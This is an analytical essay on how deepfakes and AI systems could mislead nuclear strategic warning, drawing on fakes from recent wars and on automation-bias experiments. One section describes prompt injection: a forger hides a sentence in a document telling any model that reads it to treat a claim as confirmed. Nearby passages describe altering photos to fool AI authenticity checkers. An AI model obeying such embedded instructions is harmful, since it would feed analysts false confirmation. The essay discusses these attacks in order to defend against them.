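The June 2023 deepfake of President Vladimir Putin was closer to the kind of event that strategic warning is meant to detect. Hackers broadcast it on television and radio in Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov, Russian cities near the Ukrainian border. The fake Putin reported a Ukrainian incursion, declared martial law and warned of a general mobilisation, according to Semafor. The Kremlin confirmed the hack the same day and said it had regained control of the networks.

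A mobilisation order is a classic sign that a state is preparing for a larger war, so foreign analysts would have had good reason to take the broadcast seriously until the denial. Events at the time also made it plausible. The German broadcaster DW reported that people really had left parts of the border area because of shelling, and that Moscow had accused Ukrainian troops of a raid there.

### India and Pakistan, 2025

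In May 2025, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, a video appeared to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, documented that news outlets published the admission and later deleted their reports. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) reports that the voice was AI-generated and the lip movements did not match it. An audio detector used by Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organisation, also flagged the clip as fake.

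A second fabrication reached Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, who told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistan Air Force the "undisputed king of the skies". Deccan Herald reported that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn had traced the claim to a fake front page. The page had jumbled text and misspelt the Telegraph's web address, according to Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online*.

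Both fakes were about how well the air war was going, and neither depicted nuclear weapons. But each side needs to know how badly the other has been hurt, because a government that believes it is losing may be more willing to escalate. According to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, Indian television channels carried many of the falsehoods that had started on social media. An analyst who turned to the news for confirmation could therefore have found the same false claim there.

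### Iran, 2026

The 2026 Iran war produced far more fabricated material. The New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks, with a combined audience of millions, according to The Decoder. The leading German publications Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and Süddeutsche Zeitung ran AI-generated images that had come through an Iranian agency network. A program that ranks information by its publisher's reputation would have given those images a high score.

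The most relevant fakes concerned radars. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before and after" satellite images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. DW reports that the post had more than 950,000 views, and *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports millions of views as it spread in several languages.

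Researchers found that the "before" image was a Google Earth picture of a US naval base in Bahrain, taken in February 2025. In the "after" image, the cars were still parked in exactly the same places. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool also found an invisible watermark, which showed that Google AI had generated at least part of the picture.

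The base in Bahrain had in fact been hit. Genuine satellite images showed damage there, including to a white dome visible in the fake. An analyst who correctly rejected the fake would still have been wrong to conclude that the base was undamaged, because a fake image can depict an event that really happened.

Another fake image, posted on 3 March, supposedly showed the ruins of the AN/FPS-132, an American early-warning radar in Qatar. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, compared it with satellite images of the real installation and found that they looked nothing alike. US commanders could have settled the matter by checking whether the radar was still sending data. A foreign government couldn't do that, and if it believed the image, it might think the United States had lost part of its warning network and was now more nervous about an attack.

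### Leaders who saw the fake for themselves

A fake that a leader sees on a phone can bypass collection, classification and analysis. In March 2026, a video showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. President Donald Trump called a general to ask whether it was true, Tyla reports. The general told him that nobody had hit the ship, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026).

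The check worked, but few such checks would be easier, because the navy can contact its own carrier. A video of missiles leaving a silo in China would be harder to disprove.

Trump then appears to have made the opposite mistake of dismissing real evidence as fake, which in strategic warning produces a false negative. In a post reproduced by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, he dismissed footage of Iranian "Kamikaze Boats" and wrote that they "don't exist". Reuters had confirmed footage of explosive-laden boats attacking fuel tankers near Basra and killing at least one person, according to Republic World's *Trump Accuses Iran of Using AI to Spread Fake Wartime Propaganda* (2026). Trump may have had other clips in mind, but such boats did exist.

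Leaders have also reacted to false reports before checking them. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister read an invented article in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear retaliation, and replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Meyer notes that the article named the wrong Israeli defence minister. The deception did not require AI. The exchange ended when the minister deleted the tweet.

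In September 2017, Trump tweeted about a new Iranian missile test after Iranian state media released footage of a launch. Fox News' *US officials say video of Iran missile launch is fake* reported that the footage was more than seven months old and showed a failed launch. American radars and sensors had picked up no evidence of a test at the time, according to an official quoted by PolitiFact. The United States already had the information to disprove the claim, but Trump either hadn't received it or tweeted anyway.

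A call to the other side can sometimes settle whether a report is true. In December 2025, an African head of state sent President Emmanuel Macron a worried message after seeing an AI-generated news report of a coup in France. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso had made the video, which had more than 12 million views, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). But the person on a call may be an impostor. In June 2022, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a video call with someone they took for the mayor of Kyiv. Twomey and colleagues think the caller probably used edited clips from a real interview or lip-syncing software.

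No public evidence shows that any of these fakes changed a government's formal assessment of a nuclear threat. They did change what a defence minister, a foreign minister and a president said in public, and another government could treat such statements as indicators in its own strategic warning. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because governments rarely publish their assessments and have little reason to admit that they believed a forgery.

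### Dumbacher's argument

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the best-known case for taking this danger seriously in Foreign Affairs in December 2025. She begins with the fact that a US president can order a nuclear strike quickly and without consulting anyone, so a false belief that lasts a few minutes could be enough to cause one.

Dumbacher describes two ways AI could lead leaders to believe wrongly that an attack is under way. Software that interprets warning data could "hallucinate" an attack, and advisers might accept the result because they can't see how the program reached it. A deepfake could also reach a leader through open media and make a Russian missile test or a Chinese live-fire exercise look like the start of an attack. Leaders may trust what they see on their own devices more than an intelligence report that contradicts it.

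Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command and control, and limit it to jobs such as cybersecurity, business processes and switching on backup power. People would continue to report incoming missiles, and participants in emergency conferences would consider only verified, unaltered data. Intelligence agencies would label AI-derived information and track where it came from. Dumbacher also suggests that future presidents might have to consult congressional leaders before a first strike, or give intelligence staff time to validate the information behind it.

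There is better evidence for the second danger. Dumbacher's examples are the Zelensky and Putin deepfakes. Neither is known to have fooled a head of state, so the statement that AI "can already deceive leaders into seeing an attack" went further than the evidence available in 2025. The carrier video, which appeared less than three months later, showed that a fabricated attack can reach a president directly. He asked whether it was real instead of accepting it.

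The argument about warning software is less precise. Dumbacher defines hallucination and spoofing together, as language models predicting inaccurate patterns or facts. But a classifier mistaking sunlight for a missile, an enemy sending a false signal and a language model inventing a fact are different problems that need different defences. Dumbacher also mentions the shortage of training data described earlier, which is a particular problem for the classifier.

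Banning AI from early warning would also not prevent a fabricated video on a president's phone from misleading the president. The proposals for consultation and time for validation matter more for that risk because they would work however the false belief arose.

### What can go wrong inside a language model

Strategic warning involves more text than analysts can read, so agencies have a reason to use language models for it. These models can introduce false information in three ways.

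The simplest failure is that a model accurately summarises a false report. Suppose a report that launchers have left their base is three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000, one such report would raise it to about 3 in 10,000. Five independent reports would each triple the odds, multiplying them by 243 in total and raising the chance to about 2.4 percent. But if five websites copied one fabrication, their reports provide no more evidence than a single report, and a system that counts them separately overestimates the chance of an attack about eightyfold. Later corrections may not help, because copies of the original often outnumber them. Meyer found that a web search for "Romania nuclear weapons" still returned the false 2016 story first, above the denials. A model that searches the web before answering could find it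 the same way.

A second problem is prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions meant for the model. A language model receives the analyst's request and the collected document as one stream of text, and it has no completely reliable way to separate instructions from material to be summarised. A forger might add a sentence, perhaps invisible to a person viewing the page, instructing any program that reads it to treat the document's claim as confirmed. Developers reduce the risk by training models to ignore such sentences, and they can also restrict what a model can do after reading outside material. However, a model trained to resist one attack may still be misled by a new one.

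Isolating a classified network gives limited protection here, because open-source collection involves deliberately bringing text written by strangers into the system. Bradley has raised the related worry that hostile AI agents might get into intelligence databases and quietly change the information.

Images can carry a similar attack. In the 2026 experiments at ETH Zurich described earlier, researchers altered genuine historical photographs so that commercial models labeled them fake. If an agency used such a model to check whether a picture was authentic, a forger could therefore control the answer, either to discredit a real photograph or to support a false one.

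Lastly, a language model can invent a fact even when nobody has tried to deceive it. It produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can write a sentence that is plausible but false. If an analyst asks which brigade has moved, the model may name a plausible brigade that appears in none of the documents. The invented detail will tend to fit what the other reports suggest, so an analyst who already expects an attack may not find it odd.

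Comparing the summary with its sources should expose an invented brigade. It may also expose a hidden instruction, since the summary would be more confident than the visible text justifies. But the comparison can't expose a planted lie, because the source contains it. According to Dumbacher, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, adds a disclosure when AI generated a report's content. Readers then know to be careful, but not which sentence is wrong.

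### Can detectors find the fakes?

A deepfake detector is a classifier trained on real and fabricated examples. It learns to recognise traces that particular generating tools leave, such as odd textures or a voice that lacks natural variation. A newer tool may not leave those traces, and social media platforms compress every upload, which can blur them. This is the dataset shift described earlier for radar images, and it is worse here because companies keep improving their image and video generators.

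When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine items than fakes. In a hypothetical crisis, analysts collect 100,000 images and videos, of which 1,000 are fake. Their detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine items. It therefore flags 900 fakes and 4,950 genuine items, so only about 15 percent of the flagged items are fake. If a new generator cuts the detection rate to 50 percent, the detector misses 500 fakes and still flags 4,950 genuine items. Analysts who discarded everything flagged might discard real signs of an attack.

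During the Iran war, a detector called ImageWhisperer rated one picture of burning Qatari oil fields as likely AI-generated, with 73 percent confidence. The picture had a visible Google Gemini watermark in its corner, so a person could have identified it at a glance. DW advises caution with such tools because they produce false positives.

People exposed most of the documented fakes by noticing details or comparing them with other records. They spotted the parked cars, the misspelt web address and, in another fake satellite image, gibberish coordinates. These are only the fakes that somebody caught, so they are little guide to how many went unnoticed. Such clues may also become rarer. Tuquero (2026) writes in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* that AI is making content more realistic and harder to debunk.

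Teaching people to be suspicious can also make them doubt real media. Twomey and colleagues collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine, and found that much of the misinformation consisted of people calling real media fake. They also cite an experiment in which training helped people spot deepfakes but made them 9 percent worse at recognising genuine videos. The EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that real images were wrongly flagged as false within five days in the Iran war.

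### Signed records of origin

Another approach is to authenticate genuine material. A camera or satellite operator can attach a digital signature, a code computed from the file's contents with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the holder of the secret key and hasn't changed since. Unlike a detector, this method doesn't have to be updated for each new generator.

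Digital signatures would help most with material that a government or its suppliers produce. An agency could require a signature on every commercial satellite image it buys and reject any unsigned image attributed to one of its suppliers. That would have exposed the MizarVision impostor immediately, if the real company signed its images. A signed date would also have shown that Iran's 2017 missile footage was old.

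Digital signatures help much less with open sources. Most phones and cameras don't sign their recordings, and editing or uploading a file often removes the signature, so analysts can infer almost nothing from a missing signature on a video from a war zone. A valid signature doesn't prove that the scene is what it seems either, because the camera may have filmed a dummy launcher, or an intruder may have stolen the key and signed a fabricated video.

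Watermarks instead mark the fakes. Google's invisible watermark helped expose the false radar image and another fake from the Iran war, which supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed a painted outline of an aircraft. But this works only if the forger uses a tool that adds a watermark, and a state planning to deceive a nuclear rival would presumably use one that doesn't.

### Comparison with a state's own sensors

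In *Pyrite or Panic?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Wilde argues for institutional rather than digital backstops against deepfakes. For nuclear warning, the most valuable backstop is probably a rule that nobody acts on outside media until the state has compared it with its own sensor data. This check doesn't depend on how realistic the fake is, because even a flawless video of a missile launch produces no infrared signal or radar track.

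Commercial satellites can provide some of the same protection to governments without satellites of their own. Chopra reports that when images appeared to show the passenger terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire, the satellite company Vantor used its own pictures to confirm that they were fake. But access may be lost when it is needed most. During the Iran war, many commercial providers limited public access to high-resolution images to prevent their use for targeting. According to DW's analysis, fabricated images increasingly filled the gap this left.

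The comparison works best for large physical events that a sensor was in a position to observe, such as a missile launch. The movement of a few trucks is harder to check, because a satellite may not pass over for hours, cloud may cover the site, and launchers may return to their shelters in the meantime. If the next image shows an empty road, the analyst can't tell whether the report was false or the trucks have left.

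Sensors are much less useful for judging intentions. A satellite cannot show whether a president gave an order in a closed room, and a fabricated recording of that order might sound entirely convincing. Intelligence agencies could compare the recording with other intercepts, the speaker's known movements and what the armed forces did next. A careful forger would therefore release it during a real military exercise, when satellites would show launchers moving and the recording would seem to explain why.

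## Would the people in charge notice?

Officials who want more AI in nuclear command usually promise that a person will check its output. Whether that person could tell that false data had misled the system depends on several conditions, none of which the promise guarantees.

To notice a false warning, the people in charge most need evidence that doesn't come through the suspect system, such as the direct satellite and radar data that showed NORAD's 1979 attack warning was false. They also need time to check that evidence and some knowledge of how the system fails. Someone who knows that reflected sunlight can fool an infrared sensor may check the sun's position, while someone who has seen only the system's accuracy figures probably won't. They must also be free to disagree with the system. Petrov overruled his computer in 1983 although the rules told him to rely on it, but it is hard to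 expect every officer to do the same.

Armed forces can weaken that freedom without meaning to. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that when people and machines share responsibility for a judgment, nobody is fully accountable for it, and that leaders under pressure then accept a quick answer because they assume the machine has already checked it. This is plausible, but experiments on how readily people defer to machines have had mixed results.

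### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly hidden picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

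Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. The figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much the AI influenced people, not how often it misled them.

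People also relied on the AI more when they found the task harder. They switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, some of which hid an identifying feature completely. People who failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time, while those with a perfect practice score switched 18 percent of the time.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

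| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all counted rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as an estimated share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of all counted rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most relevant to deception because it estimates how often wrong advice misled people. The cadets were misled less than half as often as the public, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The study therefore can't show why the cadets did better. Military training could explain it, but so could the three-year gap between the surveys.

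Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. This probably overstates the aversion. According to the paper, the test covered only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But the cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, which makes about 520 rounds with advice of either kind, almost exactly the number counted. The last row therefore seems to include cadets who were already right, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. Such cases could account for most of the row, since the cadets got 77 percent of the practice identifications right.

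The cadets paid more attention to a program's test record than to whether the advice came from a human or a machine. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Relying on a test record is sensible when the source is honest, but a deceiver can exploit it, because a good record is little evidence of how a program handles deliberately altered inputs.

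A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. If a nuclear warning program correctly ignores thousands of flares and fires, its operators may learn to trust it when it raises no alarm, which would help someone trying to hide an attack. But they might also learn to doubt its attack alarms, because all the previous ones would have been false. The West Point experiment can't test whether operators would trust a program that raises no alarm, because participants never had to notice that one was missing.

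### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues, is the largest of the recent military experiments. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. Participants used a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets and decided whether to approve strikes.

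Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias in one study. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated this gap. Shereshevsky doesn't give the size of the gap and warns against drawing too much from a single study.

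The result is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer recommends, but weaker evidence that they would notice a deception, because someone can trust a computer less than a colleague and still not know which of its recommendations is false. Participants may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

The extra detail brought trust in the AI up to the level of trust in a human officer, which helps when the AI is right. But if the AI raises an alarm because of false data, an explanation drawn from the same data will be false too. An officer may find "hot plume, rising fast, known missile base" more convincing than a bare alarm, even though all three details could come from one corrupted feed.

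*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* found that people deferred to AI much more in two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Participants judged whether people in images were enemies or civilians, and an unreliable AI then randomly disagreed with some of their answers. They changed their minds in most of those cases and became less accurate. They were uncertain about the images and had no good way to check the advice, whereas the West Point cadets could compare it with visible features of the aircraft. The studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that people resist bad advice best when they can check it against what they see.

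None of these experiments involved missile warning officers or a nuclear decision. Their participants worked alone, whereas a warning conference brings in many people at several sites. Having more people might help if they have different evidence, but they might also each assume that someone else has checked.

### The NATO exercise

Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* describes a NATO exercise in late 2025 in which experienced military planners worked through a fictional crisis with two kinds of AI. One consisted of trusted analytical tools and data, and the other of hostile analytical tools and deepfakes made by Reality Defender. Detailed, verified reports indicated no imminent threat, but a fabricated news video indicated that there was one.

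According to Rauschenbach, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of the fake video and ordered military action based on it. If so, they made exactly the mistake that matters for strategic warning, because they trusted a fake when they had better evidence available.

Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, and Rauschenbach runs its public sector business. The account concludes that armed forces urgently need automated detection at every level of command. A company can report a true result that happens to suit it, of course, but this report leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to judge the result:

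- how many planners took part, and how many of them believed the video;
- how much time they had, and whether they could ask for confirmation;
- what a comparison group did with the same reports and no video.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the video affected the planners' decisions. Some planners might have ordered action anyway, and the hostile analytical tools may also have influenced them. Exercises could also exaggerate the effect, because participants know that the organisers included each event for a reason and may take a sudden video of an enemy attack as a cue to act.

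NATO has published little that would fill these gaps. Rauschenbach says that the exercise was part of the Innovation Continuum, a yearly NATO programme for testing new technology, and that Allied Command Transformation and the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, ran it. The programme's final event of 2025 took place in Istanbul in October, which fits the date, but nothing confirms that the deepfake trial happened there. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) covers secure communications, drones and sea mines, but neither it nor NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) mentions deepfakes. A later review of the programme, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026), lists cognitive warfare only among the topics for 2026. Biometric Update's *With NATO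 experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account and adds no independent evidence.

NATO may not want to publicize its planners' mistakes, so this silence doesn't show that the account is wrong. At most, the exercise suggests that some experienced planners, under time pressure, can prefer a vivid fake to accurate written reports. It doesn't show how often this happens or that detection software is the best remedy. A rule requiring someone to confirm a video before anyone acts on it might have worked just as well.

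### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two older military disasters show how crews read automated displays when they believe they are under attack.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The investigation only partly supports their account, because Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner.

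The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected an air attack. The investigators thought stress and expectation had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. Accurate sensor data was available in the room, but the captain acted on what people said about it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile system mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles, and Patriot batteries shot them down in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe human and machine failures that compounded each other, since the automated aid made an error and established practice favoured its automatic settings. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) puts more blame on the crews, saying they trusted the automated classification over human observations that contradicted it.

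Horowitz and Kahn's explanation seems closer to the official findings, at least for the Tornado. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide and thought the supposed missile was heading for them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. It is hard to call this simply a bias, because the crew had little independent evidence to weigh against the display.

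The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust its instruments and the Patriot crews to doubt theirs, so telling operators in general to rely more or less on machines would have helped in one case and hurt in the other. Both disasters were also false positives, in which uncertain crews concluded that they were facing the threat they expected. This suggests that mistrusting a machine doesn't necessarily make people more cautious about using force.

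Nuclear warning officers did reject the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but none of them was in the middle of a battle.

### Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children during the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran, may be a recent case of relying too much on AI. Press reports citing US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets, had helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

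Palantir disputes this and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so the public can't yet tell which account is right. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision but didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

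The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If an old record listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed the record correctly and still recommended the school as a target. Palantir could then be right that its program didn't malfunction, even if officers relied on it too heavily by failing to compare the record with a recent image. This explanation of what happened at Minab is speculative.

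We also can't tell from the campaign's pace how long anyone spent reviewing the school. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams can review targets at once.

A similar dispute surrounds Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. War on the Rocks cites reports that operators spent little time reviewing its proposals. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If that is right, training individual operators to resist automation bias would have changed little, because they were following the rules. Commanders in a nuclear warning system could likewise set a procedure that gives the software's score too much weight, and careful officers would follow it.

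### Disbelieving a true warning

Making officers more suspicious of faked data, the obvious response, may also lead them to dismiss a real warning, and an opponent may want them to.

People face the same trade-off as a classifier with an alarm threshold. Suppose officers rate how convincing each alarm is from 0 to 100 and accept any alarm that scores above a chosen level. False alarms score 40 on average and real warnings score 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

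| What the officers do (invented numbers) | False alarms accepted | Real warnings dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything above 40 | 50% | 2% |
| Accept anything above 50 | 16% | 16% |
| Accept anything above 60 | 2% | 50% |
| Get better evidence, which raises the average real warning to 80, and accept anything above 60 | 2% | 2% |

Down the first three rows, the officers grow more suspicious but no better at telling false alarms from real warnings, so they believe fewer false alarms but dismiss more real warnings. Both errors become rare only in the last row. A skilled deceiver makes false alarms score more like real warnings, which is the opposite of what better evidence does. If the two groups had identical scores, no level of suspicion would separate them.

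An opponent could exploit this without faking anything during the attack. Take the two sensors from the earlier calculation and a crisis in which the chance of an attack in a given interval is 1 in 1,000. If officers think the chance of something setting off both alarms falsely is 1 in a million, then when both sound, they should put the chance of a real attack at about 99.9 percent. Suppose the opponent then shows that it can break into the network, and the officers raise their estimate of a false double alarm to 1 in 100. The chance of a real attack when both alarms sound is now only about 9 percent. The officers are right to be doubtful if their new estimate is accurate, but the opponent could have staged the demonstration to make them overestimate its abilities.

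Something like this can also happen in strategic warning. Krewson (2025), in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon*, cites the August 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, as a case in which deliberately created doubt made the intelligence less clear and stalled action. Other factors also delayed a military response, including a vote against it in the British parliament, so the effect of the doubt is hard to isolate. Krewson developed NATO's concept of cognitive warfare and may therefore be inclined towards explanations of this kind.

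No published experiment appears to have tested whether learning about deepfakes or falsified sensor data makes warning officers more likely to reject true alarms. The West Point figures on rejected advice are doubtful for the reasons above. The study by Twomey and colleagues described earlier cites a more relevant experiment, in which deepfake training made people worse at recognising genuine videos. However, the participants were judging clips, which is a different task from deciding whether a country is under attack.

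Officers need evidence that can distinguish a real warning from a false one, and they need it before they have to decide how to respond. An officer who doubts a track on the combined display could call the radar site and ask what its own equipment shows, as long as neither the call nor the crew's answer depends on the suspect computers. Training can teach officers which faults each check can expose.

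## Could deception lead to nuclear use?

No false alarm has ever led a government to launch a nuclear weapon. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there are no known cases of accidental war. Deception, unlike an accident, is deliberate, so the danger depends partly on who would want to deceive a warning system and what they would hope to gain.

### Who would gain?

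A state has little reason to fake its own nuclear attack on a rival, because it gains nothing unless the rival believes the fake, and a rival that believes it may launch real missiles in response. A government might fake a smaller attack to see how the rival's forces react or to frighten it into concessions, but it would be relying on the rival to discover the truth before retaliating. Testing or coercing a rival therefore seems the least plausible motive for deception.

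A state planning a real first strike would want a false negative, in which the enemy's warning system misses the attack. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) draw on three 2017 RAND workshops with specialists in nuclear weapons and AI. They warn that an attacker might think it had found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the enemy's software would judge safe even while the missiles were in flight, and might then attempt a strike it would otherwise have ruled out.

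Even if early warning missed an attack, submarines at sea could still retaliate. The attacker would mainly gain a chance to destroy land-based missiles, bombers and leaders before they could launch or escape. It would also have to hide a large attack from satellites and radars on the first attempt, with no way to rehearse. A sober planner would probably not risk the country's survival on such an attack.

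Deception could lead an overconfident planner to use nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command, control and communications did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. The paper doesn't report how often groups without an exploit did the same, so we can't tell from these figures whether the exploit caused the launches.

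A third party might use deception to make two rivals fight each other. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, imagines a crisis between State A and State B in which a terrorist group or other outsider leaks false satellite images or location data to an open platform. The material shows A's mobile nuclear launchers moving suspiciously. B can't verify it, comes under public pressure to respond, and escalates, believing that A is attacking. Johnson concedes that software might expose the forgery, or that A might reassure B privately. A modest precedent occurred in 2017, when fake mobile and social media alerts ordered US military personnel to leave the Korean peninsula.

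Few actors have a motive to provoke a nuclear war between two other states. Most governments would suffer badly from one, through fallout, economic collapse or being drawn in by their alliances. A terrorist group might not care, but it would struggle to put false missile tracks into a military network. It could much more easily fabricate signs that a state is preparing to attack, but these usually leave time for checks. Someone may well attempt such a deception, but success looks much less likely.

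A weaker state might want only to make its rival's warning system unreliable. Repeated false alarms would tire the crews, reveal how they respond and teach them to doubt real warnings. This is probably the most plausible of the hostile motives, because it works even if nobody believes a nuclear attack is under way, and jamming and decoys are ordinary military practice. But the deceiver could easily misjudge the reaction. Johnson points out that a state that finds spying software in its warning network may fear that the software can also shut the network down. The state could then mistake harassment for the start of an attack.

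Every state with mobile launchers also has a defensive reason to deceive. If a rival's software could track the launchers, the state might fear losing them in a first strike. Geist and Lohn argue that fooling the software could restore the state's confidence that it can retaliate, which would make war less likely. But a dummy launcher meant to protect the real ones could look to the rival like an extra missile preparing to fire.

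### From a false alarm to a launch

A false alarm is unlikely to lead to a launch unless it comes during a crisis, fits what leaders expect, gets past the checks, and occurs under a policy that favours launching early. The table compares an accidental alarm with one timed by a deceiver, using invented numbers. Each number is the chance that a condition holds if those above it do, so multiplying the numbers gives the overall chance.

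| Condition (invented numbers) | Accidental alarm | Alarm timed by a deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis is under way | 1 in 20 | Certain |
| The alarm fits what leaders expect | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| It survives the checks | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The policy and the leader favour launching early | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| All four | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,250 |

The deceiver's data is no more likely to pass the checks, but a launch is 80 times more likely because the deceiver chose the moment and the story. A real crisis would probably weaken the checks too. Johnson notes that people under such pressure tend to see unusual events as threatening, and that routine troop movements can look more menacing after an alert.

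Each of the best-known false alarms failed to meet at least one of these conditions. In 1979 and 1980, officers found no sensor data to support the attacks shown on their screens. In 1983, relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad, but five missiles didn't look like the attack Petrov expected. According to Horowitz and colleagues, he still put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he reported a malfunction. Another officer with the same doubts might have reported an attack.

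### Launching on warning or waiting for detonations

A leader who considers launching on warning has to weigh the harm of being late against the harm of being wrong. Suppose *p* is the chance that the attack is real, *B* is what the country loses by waiting if it is, and *C* is the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Launching early makes sense only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

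If starting a war by mistake is ten times as bad as the loss from waiting, the leader should be at least 91 percent sure that the attack is real, or 99 percent if it is a hundred times as bad. No leader would do this calculation during an attack, but it helps explain why states choose different policies. The loss from waiting, *B*, is large for a state whose missiles sit in known silos, because it could lose most of them. A state with submarines at sea loses much less by waiting, so it can demand near certainty.

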